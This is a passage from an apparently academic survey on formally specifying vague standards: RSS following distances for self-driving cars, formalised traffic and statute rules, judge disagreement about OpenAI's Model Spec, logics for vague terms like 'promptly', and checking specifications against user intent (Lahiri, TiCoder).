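Engineers at Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, had already tried to make a similar legal idea exact. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises one interpretation of that duty for cars.

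"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" seeks a proof of safety because, it argues, testing would take too long. It puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and argues that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times better. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Road data are more useful for outcomes more common than death. The Department for Transport cites research by the operator Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. But an engineer can't use an average over one company's fleet to work out how closely one car should follow another.

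No rule can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars on every side, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and that can absorb reasonable mistakes by others. They start from five rules:

1. A car must not hit another from behind.
2. It must not make reckless cut-ins.
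3. It must wait for others to give way and never force them to.
4. It must take extra care where it cannot see far.
5. It must prevent any accident that it can prevent without causing another.

They want their version of these rules to agree with how people interpret the law, which they call soundness (a different property from the soundness of a verifier). They also want it to permit agile driving and to be simple enough that engineers can prove a car obeys it. These aims can conflict. For example, a car that never made anyone else slow down would be careful, but it could hardly ever change lanes in dense traffic.

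### The following distance and its proof

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a rear car and the car in front:

d = [v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)]₊

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | speeds of the rear and front cars |
| ρ | response time of the rear car |
| a | hardest the rear car may accelerate during its response time |
| b_min | least braking the rear car must apply after that |
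| b_max | hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car |
| [x]₊ | x if x is positive, otherwise zero |

The formula describes a worst case. The front car brakes at b_max and travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The rear car takes ρ seconds to react, and during that time it accelerates at the maximum allowed rate, a, covering v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaching a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_min and travels another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min). If the initial gap exceeds the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's, the cars are not touching once both have stopped.

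The proof rules out a collision before both cars stop by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max. If the cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Drivers cannot always keep the gap above d, because the car ahead may slow down. RSS defines the situation as dangerous once the gap falls below d, and prescribes a proper response. For ρ seconds the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The calculation above shows that the rear car cannot hit the front car during this response. When the danger ends, the rear car is either stationary or at a safe distance, so the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation and, by induction, to a journey of any length.

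Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The distance then depends on the rear car's response time and braking:

| ρ | b_min | Rear car's distance while responding | Rear car's distance while braking | Front car's stopping distance | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 21 m | 60.5 m | 25 m | 56.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 10.25 m | 36.75 m | 25 m | 22 m |

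Both distances have a valid proof. A car that follows at 30 m is in a dangerous situation under the first set of parameters and a safe one under the second. The choice affects everyone on the road because it changes how much traffic a lane can carry. If all cars are 4.5 m long, a lane moving at 20 m/s carries about 1,180 cars an hour at the longer distance and about 2,700 at the shorter one.

That choice is partly an engineering decision, since a computer may react faster than a person, and partly a judgement about what careful driving is. A car using the shorter gap must brake at 6 m/s² or harder whenever the distance falls below that gap and the response time has passed. That is hard braking, which people who answered the British government's questions said careful drivers avoid. It also puts pressure on the driver behind.

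The value of b_max is an assumption about how hard other drivers brake. If it is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary, and the required distance grows from 22 m to 47 m. If it is too low, the proof no longer covers a front car that brakes harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that setting these parameters involves a trade-off between matching reality and driving usefully. They want regulators to choose the values, but the British draft sets none.

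The formula can also give an unsafe distance if it is used without checking the conditions of its proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_min for robotic cars, which may brake more effectively than human drivers. Suppose a regulator sets b_min for such cars at 8 m/s² and b_max, the hardest braking they must expect from the car ahead, at 5 m/s². With both cars at 20 m/s and a response time of half a second, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car may still be accelerating while the front car slows, and it then needs a gap of about 2.9 m to avoid a collision. The proof requires b_min to be below b_max, but this condition does not appear in the formula.

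### Machine-checked proofs and manoeuvres with a goal

The original argument for RSS is an ordinary mathematical proof, but some common-sense rules about fault need correcting. For example, if a front car rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind, the front car is at fault, even though the rear car has "hit it from behind". RSS therefore has a separate definition for cars that are moving towards each other. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that RSS also adds a sideways distance, and that a situation between two cars is dangerous only if both distances are too short.

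Computers have since checked parts of the argument. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and proves that cars obeying the model do not collide along the lane. The paper then turns the model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, and uses monitors derived from the model to measure how well the model agrees with a driving simulator.

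A parked car satisfies the first rule because it never hits anyone from behind, just as the empty list satisfied the definition of a sorted list. Ichiro Hasuo's group in Tokyo extended RSS to cover the car's goal. In their main example, a car must pull over and stop at a chosen spot on the shoulder while keeping its distance from the cars around it. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the original rules are necessary for this task but not sufficient. A car that only brakes for short gaps could pass the spot while still in the wrong lane.

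Goal-aware RSS uses statements of the form {A} α {B} : S. According to *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), this means that if the car starts manoeuvre α when condition A is true, the manoeuvre ends with B true, and S holds throughout. In the pull-over case, S means that there are no collisions, and B in the final step means that the car has stopped at the chosen spot.

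The engineer works backwards from there. She finds the starting condition the final step needs, makes that the goal of the preceding lane change, and repeats this until she reaches a condition on the car's present position and speed. She can prove each step separately because, if α leads safely from A to B and β from B to C, then α followed by β leads safely from A to C.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) extends this logic to designs with a fallback. The ordinary controller can be an unverified black box, such as a neural network, as long as the architecture keeps it within a proven safety envelope. This is possible because RSS restricts what a car does, not how its software decides.

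### Traffic rules in temporal logic

The first of the British draft principles requires self-driving vehicles to obey traffic law and the Highway Code. Written rules are seldom complete in one place, though they look easier to formalise than care. For German motorways, *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues) had to combine the national road traffic regulation with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) found the rules for junctions too ambiguous for a car to apply directly, and had to make them concrete before formalising them.

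In the notation of the triage formula, a simple following rule might read:

G(behind(x, y) ∧ ¬recentCutIn(y) → gap(x, y) ≥ d)

A formal safe-distance rule can require that, at every moment, if car x is behind car y and y has not just cut in, the gap between them is at least d. Without the exception for cut-ins, x would break the rule the instant another driver swerved in front of it. Someone must still decide how long a cut-in counts as recent. The value of d, and the parameters used to calculate it, come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) or another source.

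Formal versions exist for parts of the traffic code. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes a project that formalised three German overtaking rules and verified them in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. It also describes a project that planned to resolve conflicts between Queensland's overtaking rules by ranking them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining rules to find such conflicts, as the pairwise checks on SLEEC rules do. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) surveyed earlier work and found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules.

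Human drivers do not follow even simple rules exactly. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compares the gaps drivers left with a German three-second rule of thumb, and finds that they violated it by around 10% on average. At 20 m/s, three seconds is 60 m, which is close to the longer of the two RSS distances above. The shorter distance is a gap of 1.1 seconds at that speed. Whether drivers break the RSS rules also depends on the parameters. In one set of benchmark traffic scenarios, cars seldom broke them under the response times and vehicle parameters that the analysts chose.

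Such measurements cannot simply replace the standard. The British draft accepts comparisons with human drivers only if the data sufficiently represent drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the traffic rules. An analyst who wants to learn a careful following distance from human data must therefore first decide which drivers were following too closely.

### Specifying the car instead of the camera

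All these proofs assume that the car locates other cars correctly, but nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian against which to verify the camera's software. Seshia and colleagues suggest that engineers first specify what the whole vehicle must do, then derive what the perception software must do. Their example is an emergency braking system in which a neural network classifies camera images and a controller applies the brakes. The specification is that the moving car keeps a minimum distance from every object. They derive constraints on the network's inputs from this specification, and testers can use those constraints to decide where to look for mistakes that could violate it.

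For example, with the RSS parameters that gave 22 m, a car at 20 m/s needs 47 m to stop for something stationary, so the network must report anything stationary in the lane before the car is within 47 m of it. The network can mislabel a pedestrian as a refrigerator and still satisfy the specification. Errors in speed matter more. If the network estimates the speed of the car ahead as 20 m/s when it is actually 18 m/s, the safe distance is 26.75 m, but the software will treat 22 m as enough.

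The requirement on the network then becomes an assumption in the proof about the car. Someone has to establish separately that the network meets it, and proofs about such networks also have limits. Using the word "object" also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. An empty plastic bag is an object, but a car that brakes hard for every bag endangers the people behind it. To exclude bags, the engineer needs a predicate that separates them from children, which is the kind of definition she was trying to avoid.

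Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address perception errors with redundancy. They require at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are then enough to validate the sensing, because the subsystems' error rates multiply. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 30,000, and the errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But heavy snow could degrade several kinds of sensor at once, which would make joint failures much more frequent. The proof about following distance is unaffected either way, because it takes the true positions and speeds as given.

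### Unreasonable drivers and excessive caution

If every driver follows the rules and brakes within the assumed limits, RSS implies no accidents. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that everyone will do so. Suppose a car follows at 22 m with the quicker settings, and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. In the worst case the rules allow, the rear car hits the car ahead at about 28 km/h.

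The defence is that RSS still identifies who was responsible, namely whoever failed to respond properly when the situation became dangerous. But this is how RSS defines responsibility, and no proof can show that a court would agree. RSS also sets a different standard from the Act. The Law Commissions, which advised on the legislation, had considered requiring self-driving cars to be as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, and RSS comes closest to that option. Parliament chose the standard of a careful and competent driver, who also avoids some accidents that would have been somebody else's fault. The fifth RSS rule comes closer to Parliament's standard by requiring a car to avoid any accident it can without causing another.

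Critics also find RSS too cautious. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes its distances as "intentionally conservative", which suits a safety guarantee but hinders a search for the hardest situations a car could still survive. Excessive caution can also be a hazard. One respondent to the British government warned that human drivers may behave more aggressively around a car that seems too timid. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. On that view, no single set of parameters would be right in both Naples and Oslo. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would let the parameters differ between robotic and human drivers, and between dry, wet and icy roads.

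According to *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), RSS and a similar model of a careful and competent driver cover only interactions among one to three road users. The paper proposes learning a benchmark from large amounts of human driving instead. RSS can still handle a crowded road by treating each neighbouring car separately and obeying the strictest of the resulting limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that they kept to this structure because, if a car also had to speed up a little whenever someone approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same moment, and the proof would have to consider all the cars together. A considerate driver with a clear road ahead might well speed up for the car behind, but the proper response in RSS does not require it, partly because the rule would have been harder to verify.

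## What can be proved when terms are vague and experts disagree?

A proof about a triage assistant or a car depends on numbers and definitions that somebody chose. A second team formalising the same text might produce a different formula. The most direct evidence on this comes from law, because several people can independently formalise the fixed wording of a statute.

### One statute, several encodings

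*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in late 2020 in which three legally trained research assistants translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into rules that a computer can run. In the first week, the coders worked alone on four exceptions that permit "fair dealing" with a protected work, such as for research or news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on names for the key terms, then worked alone on three other sections. They wrote in Turnip, a language that builds if–then rules mostly from "atoms", simple statements that are either true or false. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of coders.

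| | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared atoms | 4% | 58% |
| Shared rules | 0% | 1% |
| Shared atoms after clean-up | 40% | 85% |
| Shared rules after clean-up | 17% | 39% |

In the clean-up, the researchers standardised names and tenses, removed words such as "the", and repaired rules that would not run.

These percentages compare strings of text, so they can exaggerate disagreement. For example, the comparison counts "if A or B, then C" as different from the pair "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", although they have the same effect. The percentages can also hide disagreement, because two coders who use the same atom for "sufficient acknowledgment" of an author may still differ over whether a particular news report gives it. And because the coders worked on different sections each week, the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the meeting.

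Some of the differences could change a legal result. One section lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" have regard to when judging whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations, but the third wrote them as plain statements, which removes the duty. Only one of the three printed rules mentions how substantial the copied part is.

Two coders also encoded a provision on commercial rental differently. The provision covers literary works "other than a computer program". One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the rule, while the other wrote a general rule and a separate exception for programs that overrides it. Witt and colleagues treat both as technically sound. But in this logic a rule applies only when the system has established all its conditions. The two encodings agree when the record is complete, but if nobody has recorded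 whether a work is a program, only the second coder's general rule applies.

The coders marked vague terms with an asterisk to show that a human must interpret them, so any proof that uses the rules takes the human's interpretation as an input.

*Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) recommends a shared glossary, conventions for turning phrases into atoms, and tests on sample cases. The coder decides each case herself and compares her answer with the computer's. This comparison catches slips, but a coder who has misread the statute will expect the wrong answer, and the computer may give the same one.

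Another proposal is to involve lawyers more in the programming. According to *Catala* (2021), lawyers in French government agencies write a detailed interpretation of a statute and programmers then implement it, often without looking at the statute again. The Catala language keeps the legal text next to the code so that a lawyer and a programmer can work through both together.

Including a lawyer may not be enough, though. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 small teams an extract from US bankruptcy law and up to five hours to build a tool that advises debtors. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The extract lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support and most student loans. A person can have several of these, so the tool has to check for each one separately. Only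 two tools did so, one from each kind of team. Some teams thought that a person with debts from fraud could escape them by taking out a student loan.

Those were plain mistakes, since courts agree on how the parts of the extract fit together. The extract also says that a student loan can be cancelled if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", a phrase on which courts disagree. None of the computer-science teams recognised the phrase as legally ambiguous. Six copied it into a question for the user, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left it out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. All the law students saw the problem. One referred the user to a lawyer, and the other five made the courts' tests stricter so that a computer could apply them. Many replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled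 the loans of people above that line.

Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists would have let court clerks use their tool to decide cases, but none of the six law students would. The participants were students and recent graduates working for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to well-funded commercial projects.

### Disagreement about an AI developer's own rules

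Developers of language models also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's version, the Model Spec, by generating more than 400,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address his board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. It is hard for a model to both do as he asks and serve his company's interests.

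Three language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then read the whole Model Spec and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.42. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed nearly half the time by chance alone.

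Among the requests on which the OpenAI models' answers diverged most, a majority of judges faulted all five models 9.7% of the time. If one judge's objection is enough to fault an answer, the figure is 49.4%. So a claim that a model "complies with the Model Spec" depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined, and the Model Spec doesn't include a rule for that.

Zhang and colleagues trace much of the judges' disagreement to different interpretations of the document's principles. But a language model can also misread a clear sentence, so the kappa of 0.42 may reflect error as well as vagueness. It also doesn't measure how often human experts would agree. Comparing requests is more informative. All five models failed only 0.7% of the time when their answers were similar. If they all failed despite giving very different answers, it is more likely that no answer would have satisfied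 the document.

### Four ways to read "promptly"

Suppose the hospital from the triage example has cut the wait for the nurse to four minutes. The assistant's slowest run now takes exactly ten minutes, and a verifier has proved that the assistant always escalates within that time. The hospital then asks three specialists what "promptly" means, and they answer 5, 15 and 60 minutes.

Logicians have several ways to handle this. The table shows what each of four treatments implies about the assistant.

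| Treatment | What the hospital has to choose | Does the assistant always escalate promptly? |
|---|---|---|
| One precisification | A single deadline | Yes at 15 or 60 minutes, no at 5 |
| Supervaluation | Which deadlines are admissible | Neither true nor false if all three are; true if only 15 and 60 are |
| Fuzzy logic | A curve from delay to degree of promptness | To degree 0.91, 0.75 or 0.67 on three plausible curves |
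| Distribution over specifications | A weight for each deadline | With probability 0.67 on equal weights, 0.4 if the 5-minute reading has weight 0.6 |

Most of the systems described so far replace a vague term with one exact definition, such as a numerical deadline. It can then be proved that a program meets that definition, and anyone who disagrees with the definition can see what to dispute. But the definition may not be an admissible reading of the original term. The federal poverty line, for example, is exact and easy to code, but it is stricter than what courts mean by undue hardship. A program could provably apply it and still turn away people the law protects.

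Under **supervaluation**, an approach the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its vague terms precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The assistant would have to page a doctor within five minutes to escalate promptly on all three readings. A verifier can check this with a single proof, because meeting the five-minute deadline also means meeting the other two.

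That shortcut fails when the same vague word determines both when an act is required and when it is forbidden. Suppose the assistant must page a doctor if the patient is in danger and must not page one otherwise. One admissible reading sets the threshold for danger at a warning score of 5, and another sets it at 7. If a patient scores 6, the first reading requires a page and the second forbids it. An assistant can satisfy either reading but not both, so no design complies on every admissible reading. Engineers often hand borderline cases to a human, but here that would mean paging a doctor, which the second reading forbids.

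Supervaluation allows some useful proofs that don't require a deadline. On every precise reading of "prompt", if a page after ten minutes is prompt, then a page after eight minutes is prompt too. So if an engineer proves that a new version of the assistant never pages later than the old one, the new version complies on every reading on which the old one did. Supervaluation also makes the sentence "there is a last moment at which a page is prompt" true, because every reading has such a moment, even though it isn't the same moment on all of them. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

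In **fuzzy logic**, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies this logic to the nursing-home curtain rule, under which the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user only if she is highly distressed.

To decide whether she is highly distressed, the robot takes her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Membership functions convert each measurement into degrees, so that a heart rate might be partly "medium" and partly "high". A set of rules then assigns a level of distress to each combination: 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. Each rule has as much weight as its least satisfied condition, and the final score is the weighted average:

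D* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dᵢ is the level that rule i assigns and wᵢ is its weight. In the paper's example, the score is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

The result is sensitive to the chosen numbers. If only the medium and high rules apply, a score of 0.635 implies that the high rules have 45% of the weight and the medium rules 55%. If the designers had represented high distress by 0.7 instead of 0.8, the same patient would score 0.59 and the curtains would stay closed. The test for being dressed has a similar problem. The user rates each kind of garment, and the robot adds up the ratings of what she is wearing and compares the total with a threshold of 0.8. If she rates her top 0.4 and her trousers 0.5, she counts as dressed. But the algorithm counts equal ratings only once, presumably so that extra pairs of socks don't add up, so if she rated both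 garments 0.5, she would count as undressed in the same clothes. Assadi and Inverardi don't test their method on patients, so there is no evidence yet about which numbers people would accept.

The three degrees for the triage assistant in the table come from three curves, each of which fits the specialists' answers:

- Promptness falls in a straight line from 1 at five minutes to 0 at sixty, so a ten-minute page is prompt to degree 50/55, or 0.91.
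- It falls from 1 at five minutes to 0.5 at fifteen, and then to 0 at sixty, which gives 0.75.
- It equals the share of specialists who would accept the delay, which gives 2/3.

Since no curve rises, the degree at ten minutes is a proven minimum for every run. But the hospital still has to decide whether that minimum is high enough. If it requires a degree of at least 0.8, the deadline is 16 minutes under the first curve and nine under the second. Setting a threshold therefore makes the fuzzy specification of promptness equivalent to a single deadline, though the deadline is harder to see than if it were stated directly.

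Fuzzy logic is more useful when several vague conditions interact, but then the designer must also choose what "if" means. Suppose a patient is in danger to degree 0.6 and the page about her is prompt to degree 0.5. One standard definition, due to Łukasiewicz, gives "if she is in danger, the page is prompt" the degree min(1, 1 − 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.9. Gödel's definition gives it 0.5, because it uses the second part's degree whenever that is lower than the first's. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would pass under Łukasiewicz's definition and fail under Gödel's.

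**A distribution over specifications.** The hospital could instead treat the right deadline as uncertain and give each candidate a probability. The probability that the assistant complies is then the sum of the probabilities of the deadlines it meets. This suits cases where a right deadline exists but is unknown. For example, if the instruction's author had a particular deadline in mind and nobody can find her notes, 0.67 is a reasonable measure of confidence. It is less clear what 0.67 is a probability of if she never thought of a number.

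A probability of 0.67 reflects uncertainty about which deadline is right, not the share of patients who get a prompt response. If the right deadline is 15 or 60 minutes, every patient in danger gets a prompt response, but if it is five, every patient whose page takes longer than five minutes gets a late one. Treating more patients would average out the risk from a pager that failed at random, but it does not average out this risk. The probability also does not measure how bad the failure would be. A hospital might reasonably reject a one-in-three chance of being too slow for a ruptured artery while accepting the same chance for a sprained wrist.

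### Does this only move the vagueness?

Each treatment of vagueness puts an exact boundary somewhere. Supervaluation needs a definite set of admissible deadlines, but whether four minutes is an admissible reading of "promptly" may itself be a borderline question, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Fuzzy logic replaces a sharp line with a curve, but nobody's use of "promptly" determines whether the curve's value for a given delay is 0.91 or 0.9. The weights in a probability distribution have the same problem.

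The objection is right if the goal was to capture exactly what "promptly" means. A verifier needs exact boundaries, but an engineer can often keep the verdict from depending on the doubtful ones. If deadlines of 15 and 60 minutes are admissible and 5 is not, the verdict on the ten-minute assistant is the same whether or not 61 is admissible. The supervaluation verdict changes only if someone admits a deadline shorter than ten minutes. The fuzzy verdict is more fragile here, since three reasonable curves gave values on both sides of 0.8.

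An engineer can also leave the deadline open by treating it as a variable D and proving that the assistant complies whenever D is at least ten minutes and can fail whenever D is less. This theorem doesn't depend on what "promptly" means. The specialist who said 15 minutes can see that the assistant meets her standard, and the one who said 5 can see that it doesn't. With several vague terms, the result would be a region of acceptable values, which is harder to compute and read than a single number. The RSS formula for following distance has this form, with response times and braking rates left as variables.

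None of this helps with open texture, because no range of values for D settles whether paging a second automated system counts as escalating.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes a stronger claim, that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. Young writes this as I(O; S) < H(O), where O is the correct verdict on a case, S is the specification, H(O) is the uncertainty about the verdict, and I(O; S) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young derives this from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. That theorem alone shows only that S cannot remove more uncertainty than there is. Proving that some uncertainty always remains requires assuming that no specification determines every verdict, which is very nearly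 the conclusion. Even if the claim is true, it does not establish how much uncertainty remains or whether it concerns cases that matter. Young's practical suggestion, which does not depend on the claim, is to put physical limits on what a machine can do, such as its speed and force, so that a mistaken specification can do less damage.

### When the specialists disagree about what matters

We can't tell from the answers 5, 15 and 60 why the specialists differ. They may have been thinking of different patients, such as one with a stroke, one with a serious infection and one with a broken arm. In that case they don't disagree, and the hospital should write three rules. Or they may disagree about how fast patients deteriorate, which clinical data could help to settle.

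If the word is merely vague, each specialist will have a range of numbers she hesitates over. The one who said 15 might also accept 12 or 18, and not think a colleague who preferred either was mistaken. The hospital can choose a number within that range without overruling anyone.

A disagreement about values is different because nobody need be hesitating. The specialists who said 5 and 60 may differ as the two triage clinicians did, over how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, and each may think the other wrong. All four treatments can still process their answers, because the mathematics works on any set of numbers, but the results mean something else:

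- Supervaluation gives the specialist who said 5 a veto. An assistant that escalates within five minutes satisfies every reading on paper, but the specialist who said 60 doesn't regard it as a stricter version of what she wanted. She thinks it harms patients.
- A fuzzy degree of 0.67, taken from the share of specialists who accept the delay, is the result of a vote and not a degree of promptness.
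- The weights in a probability distribution now measure how much influence each specialist has. Someone has to justify them on those grounds.
- An average of the three answers is about 27 minutes, a deadline that none of the specialists proposed.

The leaving-it-open theorem still holds, since all three can accept that the assistant's limit is ten minutes, but it doesn't establish whether to switch the assistant on.

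The request for a paragraph promising to halve IT costs may be another such case. Two judges could agree on what every word of the Model Spec means and still disagree about whether the user's instructions or his company's interests should come first. A rule about which principle takes priority would settle that disagreement, but more definitions would not.

The bankruptcy case shows how an institution can settle such a disagreement without anyone changing their mind. Most US federal appeals courts use a strict three-part test for undue hardship, and two use a more lenient one that considers all the debtor's circumstances. Lower courts must follow the appeals court for their region, so a correct tool would apply the test used in the region where the debtor's case will be heard. Two of Escher and colleagues' teams merged the two tests into a single test that has no precedent in any court.

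## How can anyone check that a formal specification says what the expert meant?

The two bankruptcy tools that merged the courts' tests had the wrong rules, but a verifier could still have proved that they followed those rules exactly. Someone who knows the standard has to compare it with the formula, and often can't read the formula.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, considers checking a specification against the user's intent the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. A language model can now write a program and a formal specification for it, and existing tools can check whether the program meets the specification. But only the user can judge whether the specification says what she meant. Suppose she asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. She may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any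 number that appeared twice. Engineers can specify either version exactly, but logic alone cannot show which one she wants.

Lahiri uses "intent formalisation" to mean turning such requests into specifications that a computer can check. He distinguishes it from autoformalisation, the machine translation of natural-language text into a formal language. The goal of autoformalisation is to translate a complete text faithfully, but a user's request usually leaves things out, so even a perfect translation of it has the same gaps.

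### Correct outputs and altered outputs

Lahiri proposes two tests of a specification that need only example inputs and their correct outputs. The specification should accept every correct output, and it is too strict if it doesn't. It should also reject altered versions of those outputs, and it is too permissive if it doesn't. The score on this second test is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. Lahiri calls the two properties soundness and completeness, but soundness of a specification is unrelated to soundness of a verifier.

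His main example is a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong". It has two conditions:

- For every x, if x is in the result, then x is in both lists.
- No element appears in the result twice.

The correct result for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] is [2, 3]. The table shows what happens to that result and five altered versions of it.

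| Output | Alteration | Original specification | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | none | accepts | accepts |
| [2, 3, 4] | extra element | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 3, 3] | repeated element | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | one element missing | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | everything missing | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 2] | order reversed | accepts | accepts |

The empty list satisfies the first condition because it contains no x that could violate the condition. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore pass verification, like the sorting program in Wayne's example. Changing "if … then" to "if and only if" fixes this by also requiring every shared element to be in the result.

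On these five alterations, the score rises from 40% to 80%. The missing 20% is a fault only if the user cares about order, and the score can't show whether they do. Lahiri measures a fraction and doesn't demand 100% because several outputs may be acceptable for one input.

In the full evaluation, the automated tests found five errors that the human reviewers had missed. Three were specifications that experts had mislabelled, and two were inconsistent specifications that resulted from copying and pasting.

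Both tests depend on which examples are chosen. A specification can accept every correct output in a small set and still reject a valid output for some other input. The alterations also need to resemble mistakes that people or machines make, because wild errors are easy to reject. Obtaining correct outputs is a harder problem for a professional standard. Anyone can say which numbers two lists share, but a hospital can't label a page sent at minute twelve as correct or altered until it has decided what "promptly" means.

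### Asking the user about well-chosen cases

If only the user can judge what she meant, a tool should choose its questions carefully, because her time is scarce. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called TiCoder, which uses a language model to write several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every program on every test and asks the user about the test that divides the programs most evenly. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger one. If four of eight programs pass a test, the score is 1, and if only one passes, it is 1/7. The user marks the test as right or wrong, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with her answer. If every test divides the remaining programs evenly, three answers reduce eight programs to one.

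Lahiri illustrates this with the shared-elements function. TiCoder has the user decide whether the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. She says no, which shows that she wants each shared element only once, although her request didn't mention repeats.

The user study had 15 participants, six from industry and nine from universities, though Lahiri calls them all professional developers. Each participant did three small Python tasks, using a different assistant for each task. In each task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five suggested by AI.

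| What the participant did first | Correct judgements | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; saw all five programs | 40% | 45 |
| Marked two tests as right or wrong | 84% | 28 |
| Supplied the correct outputs for two tests | 64% | 30 |

Only the 84% differs from the 40% by a statistically significant margin. The researchers also deliberately picked tests that removed one or two wrong programs before the participants looked at the rest. In ordinary use, a model's tests might not separate the programs as well.

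In one task, people's answers depended on how the question was asked. The function should return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from zero, so for [1, 2, 4, 6] it should return 0. Everyone who was shown the answer 0 agreed that it was right. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half said 0 and half said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that if the tool, TiCoder, had proposed 3, people might have approved that too. A single wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program. The researchers recommend letting users skip questions they are unsure about.

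The participants also worked from a written task, which they could ask the researchers to explain. The study therefore tested how well people apply a known intention to code, but didn't test whether they could state a half-formed intention of their own. A larger evaluation on standard programming problems replaced the user with a reference program that always answers correctly. With one question answered this way, GPT-4-turbo's top-ranked program was right on 81% of the problems in one benchmark, up from 70%. Fakhoury and colleagues treat such figures as an upper bound, since real users make mistakes.

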